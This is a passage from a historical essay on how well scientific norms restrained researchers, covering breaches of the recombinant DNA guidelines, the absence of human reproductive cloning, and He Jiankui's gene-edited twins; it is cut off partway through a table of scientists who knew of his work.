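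The judge declared two of the university's insulin patents unenforceable, one of them because of the hidden plasmid. The Federal Circuit overturned that penalty in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997). It accepted that the group appeared to have used pBR322 but ruled that a breach of NIH guidelines would not have mattered to a reasonable patent examiner. The university still lost its claims under that patent because it described the DNA for rat insulin, not human insulin. The breach itself brought the scientists bad publicity and awkward questions from senators, and they had to do the experiment again.

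Cook-Deegan thinks that if news of the breach had broken in the spring of 1977, while Congress was considering its bills, Congress might have passed a law with stricter and less flexible controls. Legislators learned of the breach that autumn, while the debate was still going on, but they passed no law. By then the insulin result had been public for four months, and the benefits of gene cloning were easier to see.

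### Harvard, Los Angeles and San Diego

Soon after the UCSF story appeared, an environmental group used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NIH about Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School. Thomas had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines and openly considered the dangers "imaginary". The NIH had no signed agreement covering his experiments. The press covered the case, and the Senate held a hearing.

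Investigators found that Thomas had never broken the safety rules. Harvard had received one agreement but not forwarded it. Thomas had misled Harvard's biosafety committee about whether his grants were on hold, apparently to hurry its approval of his laboratory, but his own researchers all said he followed the guidelines. The NIH still suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months during the inquiry. He was punished more severely for missing paperwork than the UCSF group was for using a forbidden plasmid, which suggests that the penalties depended partly on how conspicuous the researchers were.

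Martin Cline's case was much more serious because it involved patients. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited disorders of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, by putting working genes into patients' cells. He applied to UCLA's ethics board in May 1979. To avoid a second review by the biosafety committee, he promised to cut up the DNA so it would no longer count as recombinant. Four outside experts told the board the treatment was premature.

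In July 1980, before the UCLA board had decided on his application, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. Both had thalassaemia, in which the body makes too little haemoglobin. He removed cells, exposed them to the DNA, irradiated part of the patient's bone marrow to make room, and returned the cells. He had told both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The board turned down his application the day after he finished in Italy.

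Rumours spread among blood researchers. When an NIH ethicist telephoned Cline to ask about them, he denied doing the experiments. The NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to applications for NIH money and for related research. Both patients lived for at least another decade, thanks to other treatments.

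Cook-Deegan considers the punishment fair. It fell mainly on Cline's reputation, which was fitting if he wanted fame, and molecular biologists still associated his name with the misconduct more than fifteen years later. But the case shows little about norms alone, because Cline's worst offences were against federal regulations protecting people in research, and the recombinant DNA violation was secondary. The gatekeepers also failed to stop him. The Israeli hospital had relied partly on his false assurance, and he had treated both patients before anyone punished him.

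A less familiar case came to light in August 1980. *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980), an Associated Press story in the Michigan Daily, reports that Ian Kennedy of the University of California, San Diego, had acknowledged accidentally cloning the wrong virus in violation of federal guidelines. The university suspended him for one day. This was apparently a response to the theft of a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from the laboratory he shared, not to the cloning, since the university let him return once the laboratory was secure. Kennedy also spoke of threatening telephone calls and possible sabotage.

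Kennedy's case belongs with the others because he admitted a breach, though he said it was unintended. Cook-Deegan does not mention it and counts only two known violations of the guidelines, those at UCSF and by Cline. Unless a later inquiry cleared Kennedy, that count is too low. None of these scientists came to public attention through a routine inspection. Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science at Harvard, told the *Crimson* that preventing a breach there depended "totally" on self-regulation.

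### How the rules became easier to keep

While Congress debated stricter controls, the scientific case for the existing ones was weakening. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Their conclusion removed much of the original worry that bacteria would escape and infect people.

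Revising the guidelines took another eighteen months. The NIH published proposals, held meetings on viruses and plant diseases, sent a 136-page document to more than 2,500 people, and held a public hearing. The new version, issued in December 1978, lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also expanded the RAC to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee had to include at least two people from outside its institution.

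Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 rules was that they had no clear procedure for revision, so proposing a change could look like proposing a violation. Under the 1978 version, anyone could suggest a change, the NIH would publish it for comment, and the RAC would discuss it in public and vote. The NIH then changed the guidelines about every three months. By 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

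Commercial interest was growing over the same years and may have affected how quickly the rules were loosened. But the evidence for loosening them was real, and several other industrial countries seem to have relaxed their controls at about the same time. Fredrickson also resisted proposals in 1980 and 1981 to abolish the RAC and make the remaining rules voluntary, which some of the organisers of Asilomar supported. He kept the committee while continuing to relax the guidelines.

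### Why companies went along

In January 1980 the NIH added a section to its guidelines on voluntary compliance by private companies. A company could register its experiments, ask what the guidelines meant, and have new plasmids and bacteria certified, and the NIH promised to protect the company's trade secrets. Genentech and Eli Lilly were among those that submitted proposals.

Companies had practical reasons to follow the guidelines. Cook-Deegan writes that researchers, including those with private funding, understood that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. A firm hoping to sell bacterial insulin had good reason to avoid such a scandal, which could also have revived the bills in Congress. Companies that submitted proposals received advice too. The RAC drew up safety guidance for large-scale production when no other agency was ready to, and Fredrickson believed that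 this helped companies move from the laboratory to the factory without delay. In some places the guidelines were legally binding.

It also helped that companies gave up little by following the rules. The NIH had already lowered the requirements for most experiments when the voluntary scheme began, and it went on lowering them. Grace reports that industry widely followed the rules, and the evidence here doesn't contradict that. But voluntary submissions are weak evidence of full compliance, because a company would probably not have submitted an experiment it wanted to hide.

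### Was it a success?

By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones, and Talbot reported that no actual hazard had appeared. The rules therefore cannot be credited with preventing the epidemics that people had feared. It was still an achievement that biologists mostly complied with inconvenient limits for several years.

Grace finds it hard to say what would have happened if the danger had been real. The precautions would probably have helped somewhat, but the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. She points out that halving the chance of an escape helps a great deal if the germ causes stomach aches. If it could destroy civilisation and would otherwise escape about once a month, halving the chance delays the escape by roughly a month. The rules also forced many molecular biologists with little training in handling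 microbes to learn how, a benefit that did not depend on the feared hazards being real.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, present the guidelines as four decades of successful self-regulation, made possible by scientists' concern for public health and their openness to outsiders. Walters argues that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk, and that caution delayed the research by two or three years at most. He is right that a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

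Restrictions meant to last until the risks are known can slow the research needed to measure those risks. Fredrickson writes in his memoir that the original restrictions on recombinant DNA limited experiments so severely that they "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to find out how large the risks were.

The rules never faced their hardest test, because the apparent danger of cloning genes shrank as the rewards grew, and the NIH could relax the limits before many people had a strong reason to break them. Even so, Ullrich and his colleagues kept working with results they knew they should not have had, from a plasmid they had good reason to think safe. We can't tell from this what they would have done with a plasmid they thought dangerous. Cook-Deegan guesses that if the guidelines had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect, scientists would have broken them more often.

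## Why has no cloned human been born?

The recombinant DNA rules worked partly because most of the scientists they restrained depended on federal grants. Someone who wanted to clone a person would need eggs, a fertility clinic and private money, and the NIH controls none of these. Yet by October 2026, thirty years after the birth of the first mammal cloned from an adult, nobody had produced credible evidence of a cloned child. How much of this is due to the norm depends on whether anyone was able to clone a child, wanted to, and was legally free to try.

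### One lamb from 277 eggs

Scientists clone animals by somatic cell nuclear transfer. They remove the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, then place the egg beside a somatic cell (any body cell other than an egg or sperm) from the animal they want to copy. An electric pulse fuses the two and starts the egg dividing. If this succeeds, the egg becomes an early embryo within about six days, and they transfer it to a surrogate mother.

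The hard part of cloning is resetting the nucleus. A cell from an udder has the same genes as the rest of the animal but uses only some of them, and the egg has to return that cell's DNA to a state from which a whole body can develop. Before the mid-1990s, nobody knew whether an egg could do this with a cell from an adult mammal.

Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) reported in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* that a cell from an adult mammal could be used to produce live offspring. At the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, they took udder cells from a six-year-old ewe and kept them short of nutrients for five days so that they stopped dividing, which seemed to make it easier to reset them to an embryonic state. They did the same with cells from a sheep fetus and embryo.

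| Source of the cells | Eggs fused with a cell | Embryos transferred | Ewes | Pregnancies | Live lambs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult udder | 277 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetus | 172 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Embryo | 385 | 87 | 32 | 15 | 4 |

Dolly, born in 1996, was the only lamb produced from the adult cells, out of 277 fused eggs and 29 transferred embryos. Across the three groups, 62% of the fetuses seen on early scans were lost, compared with about 6% after natural mating. One of the eight lambs born died within minutes.

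Another cloned ewe, born not long after Dolly, panted constantly. Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky* reports that the researchers put her down within a few weeks and found that her lungs had not developed properly. Ian Wilmut, who led the Roslin group, asked who would be responsible for a child born like that.

### Agreement about babies, deadlock over embryos

Within days of the Dolly paper, President Clinton barred federal funding for attempts to clone people and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to advise him. The commission concluded in *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) that any attempt to create a child by cloning would be unethical because the technique was not yet safe. It left open whether cloning would still be wrong if the technique became safe.

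The commission wanted the funding moratorium to continue, and it wanted private clinics and researchers to comply with it voluntarily. Professional societies would declare any attempt to clone a child "irresponsible, unethical, and unprofessional". Congress would also prohibit such attempts, but the law would require it to review the prohibition after three to five years. An oversight body would first report on the science and the ethics, so the statute would have worked much like a true moratorium.

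Clinton proposed legislation that June, but Congress never passed a federal ban. Almost everyone opposed reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby; the dispute was over research cloning. In research cloning, scientists make a cloned embryo, grow it for a few days and take stem cells from it, which destroys it. In 2001 the House of Representatives passed a bill to criminalise both kinds of cloning, after rejecting an alternative that would have banned only reproductive cloning. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning but split 10 to 7 in favour of a four-year moratorium on research cloning (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

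The United Nations had the same problem. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but other governments wanted to prohibit research cloning as well. In November 2003, delegates voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the debate for two years, according to the record of the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

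In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, and UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) adds that 36 countries were absent, so fewer than half the members voted in favour. Britain had already outlawed the cloning of babies. It opposed the declaration because the text did not clearly permit research cloning, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. The vote was therefore a poor measure of opinion about cloned babies.

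National laws left many gaps. By 2002 nineteen countries had signed a European protocol against reproductive cloning, and five American states had bans. California's law covered only human eggs, so it would not have applied to someone who used a cow's egg. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over any clinical attempt, but some lawyers doubted that courts would agree, because the agency regulates treatments and pregnancy is not a disease.

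### Why the National Academies wanted a statute

In January 2002 a panel of the US National Academies concluded that a voluntary moratorium on human reproductive cloning, like the one scientists had adopted for recombinant DNA, would probably fail (National Research Council, *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning*, 2002). Maxine Singer, co-author of the 1973 letter on recombinant DNA, chaired the panel's parent committee.

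In its view, the recombinant DNA pause had held partly because the scientists best able to do the experiments agreed to wait, and biologists had followed the later guidelines partly because they could lose federal grants. Many private fertility clinics already had the skills and equipment needed to clone a person. Most of these clinics took no federal research money, and several groups had announced that they would go ahead with cloning.

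Ethics review was also easy to avoid. A clinic without federal funding could call cloning "innovative therapy" instead of research and claim that the rules for human experiments did not apply. The panel therefore recommended a ban with substantial civil or criminal penalties. It wanted the ban reviewed within five years, but reconsidered only if new evidence showed that cloning was likely to be safe and a broad national debate supported reconsidering it.

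Congress did not act on this advice, and no cloned child is known to have been born since. This does not refute the panel's argument that a voluntary moratorium would not bind people outside the research community, several of whom were already trying to clone a human.

### The people who said they would do it

Richard Seed, a physicist, was among the first to announce a plan to clone people, but seems to have done nothing about it. Two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a cloned baby within two years. The Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believed that aliens had told them to clone humans, founded Clonaid in 1997.

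Antinori, Zavos and Brigitte Boisselier, the biochemist who directed Clonaid, defended their plans before the National Academies panel in August 2001. They argued that fertility clinics had better methods for growing embryos than animal laboratories did, that doctors could screen out defective embryos, and that informed adults should be free to accept the risks. The panel replied that many defects in cloned animals appeared only late in pregnancy or after birth, and that no tests existed for the relevant faults. The child would bear the greatest risk and could not consent to it.

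Scientists who had cloned animals opposed the plans too. Jaenisch and Wilmut (2001) wrote in *Don't Clone Humans!* that they would never favour copying a person, but that their immediate concern was the record of failure in animal cloning.

On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced that a cloned girl named Eve had been born the day before. By 2004 it claimed fourteen cloned children. It refused independent tests, supposedly to protect the families' privacy, and few people believed its claims. Comparing the child's DNA with the donor's would have largely settled the matter, and the Roslin group had published such a comparison for its lambs.

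Antinori and Zavos both claimed pregnancies but never announced a birth. First Things' *Attempts at Reproductive Cloning Ongoing* (2006), a sceptical commentary, reports that Zavos later claimed to have transferred cloned embryos to several women, none of whom became pregnant. He also claimed to have made four-cell embryos, which would have proved little because an egg contains enough material to divide a few times without a working nucleus.

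These people kept their plans despite disapproval. Disapproval may have discouraged scientists who knew how to clone animals from helping them, but there is little direct evidence of this. If they did try to clone a human, as they claimed, they had already broken the norm, and technical failure prevented a birth.

### What the laboratories could do

For several years, scientists seemed closer to cloning human embryos than they were. In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported that he had cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them. The next year he claimed eleven more stem cell lines, made from 185 eggs. By December 2005 investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent. In other laboratories, cloned human and monkey embryos still stopped growing after a few divisions.

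In 2013, after years of work that used more than 15,000 monkey eggs, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon finally cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them. One change that helped was adding caffeine to the fluid in which the embryos grew. Other laboratories soon repeated the work. In the essay *Human reproductive cloning*, the Stanford law professor Greely (2020) found no sign that Mitalipov or anyone else had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman.

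A Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in January 2018. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reports that the team put 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogates, resulting in six pregnancies and two live births. The team had less success with cells from adult monkeys. According to HealthDay's *Cloning by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer Feasible in Monkeys*, transfers to 42 surrogates produced 22 pregnancies and two babies, both of which soon died. The adult-cell result matters more for human cloning, since anyone seeking a clone would usually want to copy someone already born.

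The same laboratory soon showed that the method no longer depended on fetal cells. In *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) used cells from a 16-month-old animal, transferred 325 embryos to 65 surrogates and obtained five monkeys. But only 1.5% of the transferred embryos became live monkeys, compared with 2.5% of the fetal-cell embryos a year earlier.

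*Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, a 2024 paper on cloning rhesus monkeys, gives typical live-birth rates of 1% to 3% for most mammals and 5% to 20% for cattle. It links the losses particularly to abnormalities in tissues that support the embryo, such as the placenta. Better genetic screening of the embryo would not necessarily detect these problems.

### Four explanations

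Law by itself explains the least. The FDA stopped Clonaid's work at a laboratory in West Virginia, and Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. Greely points out that many countries never banned human cloning, and that between the early 2000s and 2020 people stopped announcing plans to clone someone even though the laws changed little. Laws still made an attempt more expensive, because avoiding them meant moving staff, eggs and patients abroad.

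**Low success rates and danger** are enough to explain why no cloned human was born before 2013, because until then nobody could reliably grow a cloned human embryo beyond a few cells. They remain a strong explanation. In the two successful macaque experiments, each live birth took about 40 to 65 embryos and 10 to 13 surrogates. Human rates might be better or worse, but a doctor would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps dying newborns. A secret project would need many women, any of whom could reveal it.

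Scientists and ethicists condemned human cloning mainly on the grounds that it was dangerous, so the danger and the norm are not entirely separate explanations. So far the norm has mostly forbidden something that a careful doctor would refuse to do anyway. Nobody knows how well it would hold if cloning became about as safe as in vitro fertilisation.

The best evidence for the norm comes from the laboratories that learned to clone human embryos. In 2002 the law professor Alexander Capron argued, in a statement published by the Center for Genetics and Society, that if any laboratory were free to make such embryos, someone would clone a baby or at least make a serious attempt. Several laboratories have made them since 2013, and no serious attempt to clone a baby has come to light. However, these researchers wanted stem cells, not babies, and Mitalipov's group had failed to produce baby monkeys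 from its cloned embryos, so they gave up less by not trying to clone a baby than their technical skill suggests.

**Weak demand** is another plausible explanation, one Cook-Deegan suspected in 1997. Most infertile couples have other options, including donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would mainly appeal to people who cannot otherwise have a genetically related child, or who want a copy of a particular person. Researchers also lost much of their reason to make cloned embryos after 2007, when biologists learned to turn human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. This method doesn't require eggs or destroy embryos.

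Greely doubts that the desire for clones has disappeared. Some parents still grieve for a child, some billionaires still hope to live forever, and companies stay in business by cloning pets. But pet cloning is weak evidence of how many people would pay for a cloned child, since a customer who accepts dead puppies could still be horrified by the same losses in a human pregnancy.

Greely is most puzzled that people stopped announcing plans to clone humans. Technical difficulty does not easily explain this, because cloning was harder in 2001, when announcements were common. A more likely reason is that publicity became harder to get. Clonaid had already claimed without proof to have cloned fourteen children, Hwang's fraud had made people suspicious, and gene editing offered ambitious scientists something newer. If so, the lack of announcements after 2008 is only weak evidence that the norm had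 grown stronger.

Better evidence could separate these explanations. Fertility clinics could disclose how often people ask for cloning and why the clinics refuse. Many refusals of people who could pay would support the norm as an explanation, especially in countries without a ban, while a lack of requests would point to weak demand. Comparing attempts in countries with and without bans would help show the effect of law. The clearest test would be whether clinics in countries without a ban still refused paying customers once monkey cloning was nearly as safe as ordinary fertility treatment. Neither danger nor law could explain those refusals.

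### Unused gaps and new ventures

Some people with the necessary skills seem not to have used gaps in the law to try to clone a person. After 2013, several laboratories could make cloned human embryos, and a willing researcher could have taken the technique to a country with no ban. However, a laboratory that could make an embryo could not necessarily produce a healthy child from it. Until someone can, the fact that these legal gaps went unused is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems.

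Private investors look for gaps in the law when they want a technology badly enough. The Wall Street Journal's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned. Tech Titans Trying to Make One Anyway* (2025) describes an American startup's search for countries that would allow it to edit embryos. No similar search for a place to make cloned babies has become public.

Interest in cloned bodies for other purposes may be growing. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the founders of R3 Bio, a Silicon Valley startup, had pitched the idea of using human clones without working brains as replacement bodies. The magazine cited a 2023 letter in which one founder, John Schloendorn, discussed "body replacement cloning", according to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*. The company told the magazine that allegations of any intent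 to create human clones were "categorically false".

R3 Bio later stated that it worked only with microscopic structures in cell culture and did not encourage sensational coverage. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) mocked this statement for not addressing whether the coverage was accurate. The company's earlier denial, however, had been direct. Nobody has reported that R3 Bio has made a cloned human embryo. If the magazine's account is right, people may be tempted to clone humans because they want to live longer, a wish that fertility treatment does not satisfy.

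Another company openly promotes cloning but rejects cloned children. *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026), a press release from the South Korean firm Clonell Therapeutics, advertises treatments for 34 diseases using stem cells from cloned embryos grown for seven days. The firm's chief scientist worked on the 2013 Oregon experiments. The medical claims are marketing, and the release includes no trial results. But if clinics began making cloned embryos for paying patients, many more people would know how to do it, and some would work outside the research institutions that have so far kept such embryos in the laboratory.

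## How did He Jiankui get past the norm against editing embryos?

As far as anyone knows, the laboratories that learned to clone human embryos never tried to turn one into a baby. But in November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. (He is his family name.) Scientists had published statements against this for years, and dozens of people outside his project had known or suspected what he was doing.

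### From "not at present" to "not until"

An early American version of the norm came from the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had turned from laboratory safety to gene therapy by the mid-1980s. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, trace the wording to a lunch break on 1 April 1985. Three members of the committee's working group, including Alexander Capron, drafted a paragraph stating that the committee "will not, at present, entertain" proposals for heritable changes. The committee would consider treatments that altered only a patient's somatic cells.

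The working group refused heritable gene therapy partly to protect somatic gene therapy from public alarm about altering future generations. Researchers gave up little by this refusal, since nobody could have altered a human embryo responsibly in 1985. Only scientists with NIH money were bound by it, while privately funded scientists could choose whether to ask for the committee's review. The sentence stating the refusal stayed almost unchanged until 2019, when the committee's oversight role ended.

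Many governments went further. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine as an example of a broad Western consensus for banning deliberate heritable changes. *Rewriting the human genome, rewriting human rights law?* (Van Beers, 2020) finds that most legal systems prohibit or severely restrict such changes.

The norm became harder to keep after 2012, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed how to use CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. In January 2015 Doudna and 17 others, mostly biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss the consequences. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the episode, reports that the letter that followed urged scientists to "strongly discourage" any attempt at heritable editing in the clinic and to support open laboratory research on its safety. David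 Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar conference forty years earlier, were among the letter's authors. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* recounts that the group also observed that clinical attempts were already "illegal or tightly regulated" in countries with advanced biology. Edward Lanphier of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and his colleagues also called for voluntary restraint in a second letter.

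Later writers have disagreed about what the Napa group asked for. *Trust in Science* treats the request as a voluntary ban, while *Emerging ethical perspectives*, a review of the debate, describes a self-imposed temporary moratorium. Both readings are understandable because the group wanted expert forums and a globally representative body to discuss the matter further, but did not say what conclusion would end the restraint.

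The Napa group knew that a Chinese paper was coming. In April 2015 a team led by Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University, with Puping Liang as first author, reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos. The embryos had an abnormal extra set of chromosomes and could not have become babies, so the experiment did not breach the norm as the Napa group had defined it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies* (2018), leading Western journals rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds, before an obscure journal in Beijing published it. Doudna later said that heritable editing became inevitable once someone had used CRISPR on human embryos.

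Some institutions responded with firmer language. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, called altering the germline of embryos "a line that should not be crossed" and refused to fund any gene editing in embryos. The International Society for Stem Cell Research called for a moratorium on clinical use. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* lists both statements. From 2016, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from acknowledging applications for heritable editing, which in effect outlawed it in the United States.

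In December 2015 almost 500 people attended an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. It limited such trials to preventing severe disorders caused by a single gene, and required an effective regulatory system. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, takes this to mean that heritable editing was not yet permissible but could become justified for certain medical purposes. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an influential British body, concluded that heritable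 editing "could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances", as quoted in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*.

In just over three years, expert groups had gone from discouraging every clinical attempt to describing when one would be acceptable. The summit organisers had wanted societal consensus, but the later committees softened this condition to extensive public participation, which can happen without agreement.

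Conditions do not necessarily weaken a norm. Biologists accepted the recombinant DNA pause partly because they knew it would end, and then the NIH's committee judged which experiments could go ahead. For heritable editing, no international body had the job of deciding whether the conditions had been met. The 2017 committee left that to national governments and "voluntary self-regulation", and acknowledged that its criteria were "necessarily vague".

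### A trial in Shenzhen

He Jiankui was an outsider to the field of embryo editing. He earned a doctorate in biophysics at Rice University under Michael Deem, then worked at Stanford under Stephen Quake, an expert in DNA sequencing. In 2012 he returned to China with a reported $6 million from a Shenzhen recruitment programme and founded Direct Genomics, a company that made sequencing machines. In *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, a reconstruction for the journal *Science*, Cohen (2019) reports that many of the scientists he later confided in met him through that company.

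His target was CCR5, a gene for a protein on the surface of immune cells that HIV uses to establish an infection. A small percentage of people are born with a version called delta 32, which lacks 32 letters of DNA and can make them immune to HIV. The team planned to edit the embryos of couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The edit was not needed to stop the father from infecting the child, because the team also washed the sperm to remove fluid that may carry the virus, as fertility clinics have long done. It was meant to protect the children from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid by other means.

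He Jiankui applied to Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital for ethics approval on 7 March 2017, a few weeks after the National Academies' report came out. His application described the work as a great achievement in science and medicine following in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had earned a Nobel Prize, and claimed that the children would also resist smallpox and cholera. Seven names appear on the approval. The chairman of the ethics committee, Lin Zhitong, had once been a director of Direct Genomics.

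That month the team began recruiting through Baihualin, a support group in Beijing for people with HIV. The group's leader told the Associated Press, in a story printed by the Daily Herald, that people with HIV often lost jobs or had trouble getting medical care if others found out. Chinese rules also barred them from fertility treatment. Some couples may therefore have seen the trial as their only chance of having a child safely. The team offered treatment and allowances worth about $40,000, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*.

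Two couples came to SUSTech on 10 June 2017 for a 50-minute consent meeting. He Jiankui and a junior colleague took them through the forms while Deem and a Chinese genome scientist watched, and someone filmed it. Both couples agreed, and six more joined later. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, point out that the form called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research". The form mentioned that the editing might hit the wrong part of the genome but did not explain the possible consequences. In their account, the team also did not tell the couples that sperm washing alone would protect a child from the father's infection.

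The team injected a single sperm into each egg and then added the editing tool. After three to five days they removed a few cells from each embryo to check whether the edit had worked, and the couple chose whether to use edited or unedited embryos. By He Jiankui's count, reported by the Associated Press on Medical Xpress (2018), 16 of 22 embryos were edited, and the team used 11 embryos in six attempts before the twin pregnancy. The girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018. Another woman was already pregnant with an edited embryo, and a Chinese court later confirmed that this child had been born.

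### What the edits did

In an unpublished manuscript, the team claimed to have reproduced the natural mutation, delta 32. *China's CRISPR babies* (2019), in MIT Technology Review, printed excerpts from the leaked manuscript with comments from four specialists. Neither girl had delta 32. CRISPR had made new changes in the same gene, CCR5, and nobody had tested whether those changes blocked HIV. Everyone inherits two copies of CCR5. By the team's account, one twin had changes in both copies and the other in only one, so the second could expect partial protection at best.

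The team's own data seemed to show that the embryos were mosaics, meaning that different cells carried different edits or none. Many researchers who studied the slides concluded that both girls had some normal CCR5 and were fully susceptible to HIV. The team found one unintended change elsewhere in the genome but could not rule out others, because the cells it removed for testing never became part of either child.

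Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, said the team could have kept the embryos frozen while it made the same changes in immune cells in a dish and exposed those cells to HIV. Instead, the team planned to draw the girls' blood and test their cells after birth.

He Jiankui already knew about these problems. At a small meeting in California in early 2017, he described the unwanted cuts that CRISPR could make and said that creating gene-edited people before solving such problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to the hospital. At a conference the following July, with couples already enrolled, he urged colleagues to go slowly because a single failure might kill the whole field.

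### University, hospital, law and money

After the announcement, SUSTech said it had been unaware of the research. The consent meeting took place at the university, but SUSTech's claim is hard to check because it never held the independent international inquiry it had promised. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Cohen he found it inconceivable that the Chinese government did not know, since He Jiankui was not particularly secretive and China has extensive surveillance. Church was inferring what the government could have known, and no document has come out to support his inference.

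HarMoniCare said that the ethics committee had never met about the project, that the signatures were probably forged, and that the hospital had taken no part in the treatment. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but investigators in Guangdong province also concluded that the approval was forged. Nobody independent reviewed the plan, because either the committee never had a chance to refuse it or the plan was approved by a committee whose chairman had been a director of the applicant's company.

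Some of the fertility doctors may not have known what they were helping to do. The investigators found that the team had sent other people to take blood tests in place of the couples, which hid the men's infections from the clinic. Jeanne O'Brien, a fertility specialist, told MIT Technology Review that IVF looks much the same with or without CRISPR, so the team would have needed only one embryologist willing to inject it.

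Chinese rules were clear about the norm but had little legal force. In 2003, two ministries issued ethical principles that ruled out placing a genetically modified embryo in a human reproductive system. Chen and colleagues describe these principles as non-binding and say that China had no explicit, legally binding rules on altering the human genome when the team did the work. The state news agency nevertheless reported that the investigators had found the editing to be "banned in China". A researcher who read the rules in 2017 would have known that the government disapproved, but could have been unsure whether or how it would punish him.

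No funder stopped He Jiankui, and it is unclear whether any could have. The leaked manuscript does not name its sources of money, and *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, a 2022 review, still lists the financial connections among the unknowns. In 1977, a biologist who broke the NIH's guidelines could lose the grants that kept a laboratory open. He Jiankui owned or held large stakes in several companies and had generous government support for his other work, and editing a few dozen embryos in Shenzhen cost little compared with those resources.

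Investors might have been another check on him if he had needed them. In August 2017 he asked Steve Lombardi, an American consultant, to find backers for a company offering "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand. Lombardi warned him about the ethics but lined up investors anyway. He Jiankui withdrew in January 2018. In August 2018 he began discussing a clinic in China with John Zhang, the head of a large New York fertility centre. Zhang says he was not involved with the edited babies and considered CRISPR too unreliable for such use.

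### The people he told

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's public relations adviser, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before the news broke. Ferrell called them the "circle of trust". Cohen and MIT Technology Review found out what several of the scientists had learned and how they reacted.

| Scientist | What he knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Deem, Rice University | Watched the first consent meeting; the manuscript lists him as an author | Told the Associated Press that the couples understood the risks; his lawyers later denied that he had met the parents of any edited child |
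| Yu Jun, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Was in the room at the same meeting | Says he paid no attention and did not know of any plan to implant embryos |
| Stephen Quake, Stanford | Heard the plan early, and heard of the pregnancy in April 2018 | Says he advised against it, then urged proper ethical review; sent congratulations on the pregnancy |
| Bill Efcavitch, adviser to Direct Genomics | Heard the plan early, and heard of the pregnancy in April 2018 | Questioned the risk to He Jiankui's career and privately hoped the attempt would fail |
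| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and adviser to Direct Genomics | Heard of the pregnancy in April 2018 | Objected in writing and asked not to be "kept in the loop" |
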